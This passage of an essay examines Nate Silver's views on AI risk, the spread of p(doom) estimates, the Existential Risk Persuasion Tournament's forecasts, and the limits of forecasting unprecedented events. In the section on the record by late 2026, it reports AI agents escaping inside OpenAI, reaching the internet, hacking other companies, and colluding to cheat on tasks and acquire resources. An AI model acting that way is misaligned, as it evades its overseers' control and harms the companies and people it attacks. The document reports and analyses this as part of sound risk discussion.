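He was less sure that AI would become superhuman. He said this might even be the most likely outcome, but that nobody could assume it. In the 1980s, a chart of Japan's GDP seemed to show that the country was about to take over the world, but then growth stalled. Many curves that rise steeply eventually flatten into an S, and people can't tell beforehand which ones will. Mowshowitz dismisses most arguments against a 10, but this is one of the few that make him hesitate.

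Silver was even more sceptical about the physical world. He said he would bet money against nanobots and brain uploading on the scenario's timetable, but would give them a better chance if it were twice as long. A project can move only as fast as its slowest part, which in America may be getting a building permit or a power line. This is also the best answer to Mowshowitz's claim that AI can't stop at 9. AI could transform research and office work within a few years while construction and government held back everything else, at least for a time.

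Silver's main criticism was that the scenario left out politics. Its president didn't resemble Donald Trump, and Silver thought presidential politics would matter a great deal if everything happened within four years. Trump's tariffs, for example, might slow AI down by disrupting trade but also make China more hostile. Silver also expected a strong public backlash, possibly leading to bad regulation, because fear of AI was common in both parties and mostly justified.

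Silver and Konnikova disagreed about whether AIs could talk people into things. He thought people would be on their guard, as poker players are with a chatty opponent. Konnikova, who has spent time with con artists, said the best ones never seem to be persuading anybody. An AI could slant a summary slightly without the reader noticing. Her objection is stronger, since people can only discount persuasion they recognise.

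That August, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies*, Silver said that AI progress over the past year had been slightly disappointing, at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. He kept to his earlier guess that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the host, Tyler Cowen, said one to two.

### The record by late 2026

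The plateau didn't come. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, 2026) reports that during 2025, AI agents became able to finish programming tasks that take hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that could hack as well as a nation state. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that no one had been able to prove since 1859.

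AI has now become superhuman at mathematics, which Silver thought might take a lot longer. His doubts about AI in the physical world have held up better, because both the proof and the hacking took place entirely on computers.

These achievements raise the chance of a 10, but they don't directly affect the other half of the formula, how likely a 10 is to go badly. Other events from 2026 do. According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The three authors see this as support for a halt. It does show that capable agents can pursue unwanted aims together. But people survived this failure and could study it, and Yudkowsky's critics have long said that such failures would come first.

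The backlash Silver predicted has also arrived, and his complaint about the missing politics has held up better than his technical doubts. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the newsletter post *AI 185 Preference Cascade*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace, according to *AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026).

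The titles of his newsletter posts suggest that his own tone has sharpened too. In January 2025 he published "It's time to come to grips with AI", which Silver Bulletin later listed among its better posts of the year. He followed it in 2026 with "The singularity won't be gentle", a title that contradicts Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He published "AI is moving way too fast" on 24 November 2026. In the passage he chose to promote it, Silver (2026) calls the situation "increasingly unhinged" and says it seems insane to him that OpenAI, Anthropic and others are racing to build self-improving AI without a confident plan to control it.

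A person can believe this and still oppose a permanent stop. But waiting no longer seems as safe as it did in the quiet period. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, but also notes that there are many sceptics. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, a temporary stop of the kind Silver's argument allows. If Christiano is even roughly right about the timing, people who don't press Silver's button today can't count on being able to press it in ten years.

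## The p(doom) figures and the problem of unprecedented events

Whether anyone should press Silver's button depends on how likely doom is. The estimates in "Termination" vary widely, and so do the definitions behind them. A reader's blog post, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quotes three of the definitions. Under the strictest, all life on Earth dies, including every human. Another is the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which could happen with billions of people still alive. Under the mildest, humans survive but "a coalition of AI systems" makes the big decisions. If doom means a given outcome or anything worse, a looser definition can raise a person's p(doom) but not lower it. The highest expert estimate that the post reports from the chapter is "20 to 30 percent", far below the 90 percent or more given by MIRI's leaders.

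In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin summarised Silver's p(doom) as 2 to 20 percent. Silver didn't correct him, but neither man defined doom or gave a date for it. A gambler eventually has to act on a single number, so someone who thinks 2 percent and 20 percent are equally likely to be right should bet as if the risk were 11 percent.

In 2025 Silver gave a different set of odds in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He saw a 25 percent chance that AI "blows our socks off" fairly soon and another 25 percent chance that it does so over one to three decades. In the other half of cases, AI matters more than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally change how humans live. If the first two cases count as a 10 on his Technological Richter Scale, and a 10 has even odds of going terribly, the chance of a terrible outcome is 25 percent, which is above the top of his p(doom)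 range. He could reconcile the figures by counting some of those cases as 9s, or by saying that a terrible 10 can fall short of doom. But he probably never meant anyone to multiply them, and they are better read as rough impressions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The chapter also reports averages from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were experts on particular dangers, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. According to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants first made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good explanations.

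The XPT used two definitions. AI causes a catastrophe if it kills more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and it causes extinction if it leaves fewer than 5,000 alive. These were the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
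| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Some teams argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Neither definition covers a world in which AI rules over billions of living humans, so a superforecaster could expect that outcome and still put extinction at 0.38 percent.

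The blog post gives the chapter's averages as 8.8 percent for experts and 0.7 percent for superforecasters. These are estimates of the chance that all but 5,000 humans will be lost by 2100. The figures match neither the extinction medians nor the catastrophe medians. They may be means, which a few very high estimates can raise substantially. For example, if five experts gave estimates of 0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 30 percent, their median would be 3 percent, but their mean would be 8.8 percent, nearly three times as high. The median describes a typical expert, while the mean is more useful to somebody who has to bet without knowing which expert to believe.

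Because nobody could check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, the institute asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. The people who did best at this were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent rather than 3 percent, though that group had only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, which may have helped them predict each other's answers without making them better at predicting what AI will do.

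### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will check the answer for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

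Silver writes that the people who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along". McCluskey, who took part, disputes this. He got on well with the forecasters he disagreed with, and he thought everyone who argued about AI seemed sane and reasonably competent. They differed over a few very important factual claims. He wasn't sure whether the misreading came from Silver or from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasting famous and helped run the tournament. McCluskey saw only part of a large event, but his complaint about its design fits the results. He would have liked to concentrate on a few questions, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers spread the discussion over 59.

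A survey after the tournament gives some idea of what the superforecasters and experts disagreed about. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction assuming that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world just as much. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3 and 7 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption, but little more than twice as high once both groups assumed powerful AI and looked ahead to 2200. This suggests that much of the dispute was about timing. That is less certain because the survey question didn't specify the cause of extinction, and in the main tournament superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1 percent by 2100.

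The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. The worried participants, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates doesn't represent the gap between experts and superforecasters in general.

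### Which group has been right so far

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts came closer than the superforecasters on the four about AI. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, compared with 9.7 percent for the superforecasters.

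Both groups underestimated AI progress, experts by less, but experts were not more accurate on other subjects. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, experts by more. Specialists plausibly expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why the experts were closer on AI but further off on hydrogen. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

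The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risk, so the AI results don't translate directly to p(doom). They are evidence against low estimates that assume AI will stay weak, but they provide much less evidence about how dangerous a powerful AI would be, which p(doom) also depends on. Another test is the XPT question of whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. After AI's mathematical results in 2026, 1 percent looks much too low.

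### Starting without past cases

A forecaster usually begins with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. To estimate a senator's chance of re-election, she can count how often senators win it. Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody could have recorded it if it had, so any count of past human extinctions had to be zero.

One old way to handle an event that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession. After n trials without the event, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 3,000 centuries, which gives:

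1 / (3,000 + 2) ≈ 0.03 percent for the next century

Someone else might count Silver's five examples of level 9 inventions, from fire to nuclear weapons, all of which humanity survived:

1 / (5 + 2) ≈ 14 percent for the next such invention

The same rule applied to the same history gives a first answer of about 1 in 3,000 and a second of 1 in 7. The first class consists mostly of centuries in which humans had no means of destroying themselves. The second class has very few members, and none of them could act on its own. A worried forecaster might prefer a third class, species that met a more intelligent competitor, and get an even higher number.

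The alternative is to break the problem into steps and estimate each one. Hadshar's summary includes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that AI systems seeking power will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. He gave 65 percent to such capable systems becoming possible and affordable, 80 percent to strong incentives to build them, 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65 percent to some of them then causing damage on that scale. Each figure assumes the earlier steps:

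0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

His estimate for existential catastrophe was lower, at 5 percent. Breaking up the problem lets critics see exactly where they disagree, but small disagreements about each step compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four steps raises the answer to 25 percent, while subtracting ten lowers it to 6 percent. Silver warned 80,000 Hours that people begin by calling this kind of calculation back-of-the-envelope and later become too committed to it.

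### Poker, elections and a bet that can't pay

Silver's skill comes from feedback. He told ChinaTalk that a poker player who calls a bet with a 31 percent chance of winning, when he needed 33, has made a big blunder. Good players learn to notice the difference because they play many hands and can check them afterwards with a computer. Estimates of extinction can't be corrected this way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Silver cited Ord as giving civilisation a one in six chance of destroying itself every decade, but Ord's figure was for a century. Nobody in the conversation corrected the mistake, though one in six per decade would come to 84 percent over a century, about five times Ord's estimate.

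One-off events are hard to predict, even for people with money at stake. Silver, who advises the prediction market Polymarket, said such markets did badly on the 2025 papal conclave. Conclaves are rare and cardinals don't leak, so traders backed the obvious names. He considers political elections more regular, so easier to model.

Even so, presidential elections offer surprisingly little evidence about who forecasts them well. Imagine that the 2016 forecasts, 29 percent for Trump from Silver and 17 from the betting markets, recur at every election and that Silver's is exactly right. The average evidence in his favour from one election, measured in natural logarithms, is:

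0.29 × ln(0.29 / 0.17) + 0.71 × ln(0.71 / 0.83) ≈ 0.044

Odds of 20 to 1 in Silver's favour correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0. Collecting that much evidence would take about 68 elections, or 272 years. Forecasters can collect it faster by also predicting individual states and seats in Congress, though one polling error often affects many of these forecasts at once. They can't do the same for human extinction, because there are no smaller versions of it to predict.

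Rare events also make bad forecasts cheap. A common way to score a forecast is by its squared error. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says f, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose the true risk is 0.1 percent and she says 1 percent, ten times too much. Her expected penalty is:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent when the true risk is 1 percent has an expected penalty of less than 0.0001 for the error, and the penalty is the same if the two figures are swapped. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60 percent chance of landing heads has an expected penalty of 0.01, more than a hundred times as large. If the risk is that everyone dies, the difference between 0.1 percent and 1 percent is 72 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, but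 it would barely affect a forecaster's score in a tournament that used this formula.

Betting doesn't solve the problem either. A contract that pays out if everyone dies is worthless to its owner, so its price would be close to zero however likely doom was. To get around this, a sceptic might pay a pessimist $100 today and receive $200 in ten years if humanity is still there. But the outcome of such a bet can only count against the pessimist, since nobody will be alive to see it if he was right. Silver told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists in general have less "skin in the game" than gamblers, and so sometimes learn less about the limits of their models.

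### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases or to a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid impacts, but nobody has either for extinction by AI, so estimates of that risk rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a government should restrict people's freedom based on a judgment that reasonable people reject.

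Some evidence supports their view. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their answers differed by about six orders of magnitude depending on whether they gave percentages or odds. Readers debated this result under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Wording probably affects experts less, but the effect could still be large.

Careful forecasters can also change their estimates a great deal without learning much about AI. Liam Robins, who publishes his reasoning step by step, recently raised his p(doom) from 2.76 to 17.42 percent. He had become somewhat more worried about AI itself, but most of the increase came from a change in how he allows for disagreement. His own arguments now lead him to 42 percent, which he lowers to 17.42 because other people disagree. His old method, which he now thinks was completely wrong, shrank his earlier estimate more than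 tenfold and would have reduced the 42 percent to about 4 percent or less.

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Silver made this point to 80,000 Hours with a story about a dog named Dakota, who ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour. Transit officials had to choose between saving her and avoiding a long delay for thousands of commuters, one of whom might have been an emergency worker heading to a hospital. They stopped the trains, which put a value on the dog's life whether or not anyone wrote down a number. Similarly, a government that lets companies build superintelligence is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept.

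This reply is right, but a decision shows only that someone's estimate is above or below some threshold, and for many policies the threshold is so low that the dispute hardly matters. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold. Governments can fund safety research or require companies to report accidents without settling whether p(doom) is 0.4 percent or 3 percent.

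The p(doom) estimate matters a great deal in deciding whether a long halt is justified. If advanced AI would save 30 million lives a year, as assumed earlier, and a delay would remove the whole risk of extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would justify waiting about one year and the experts' 3 percent about eight. Silver's range of 2 to 20 percent would justify anywhere from 5 to 53 years.
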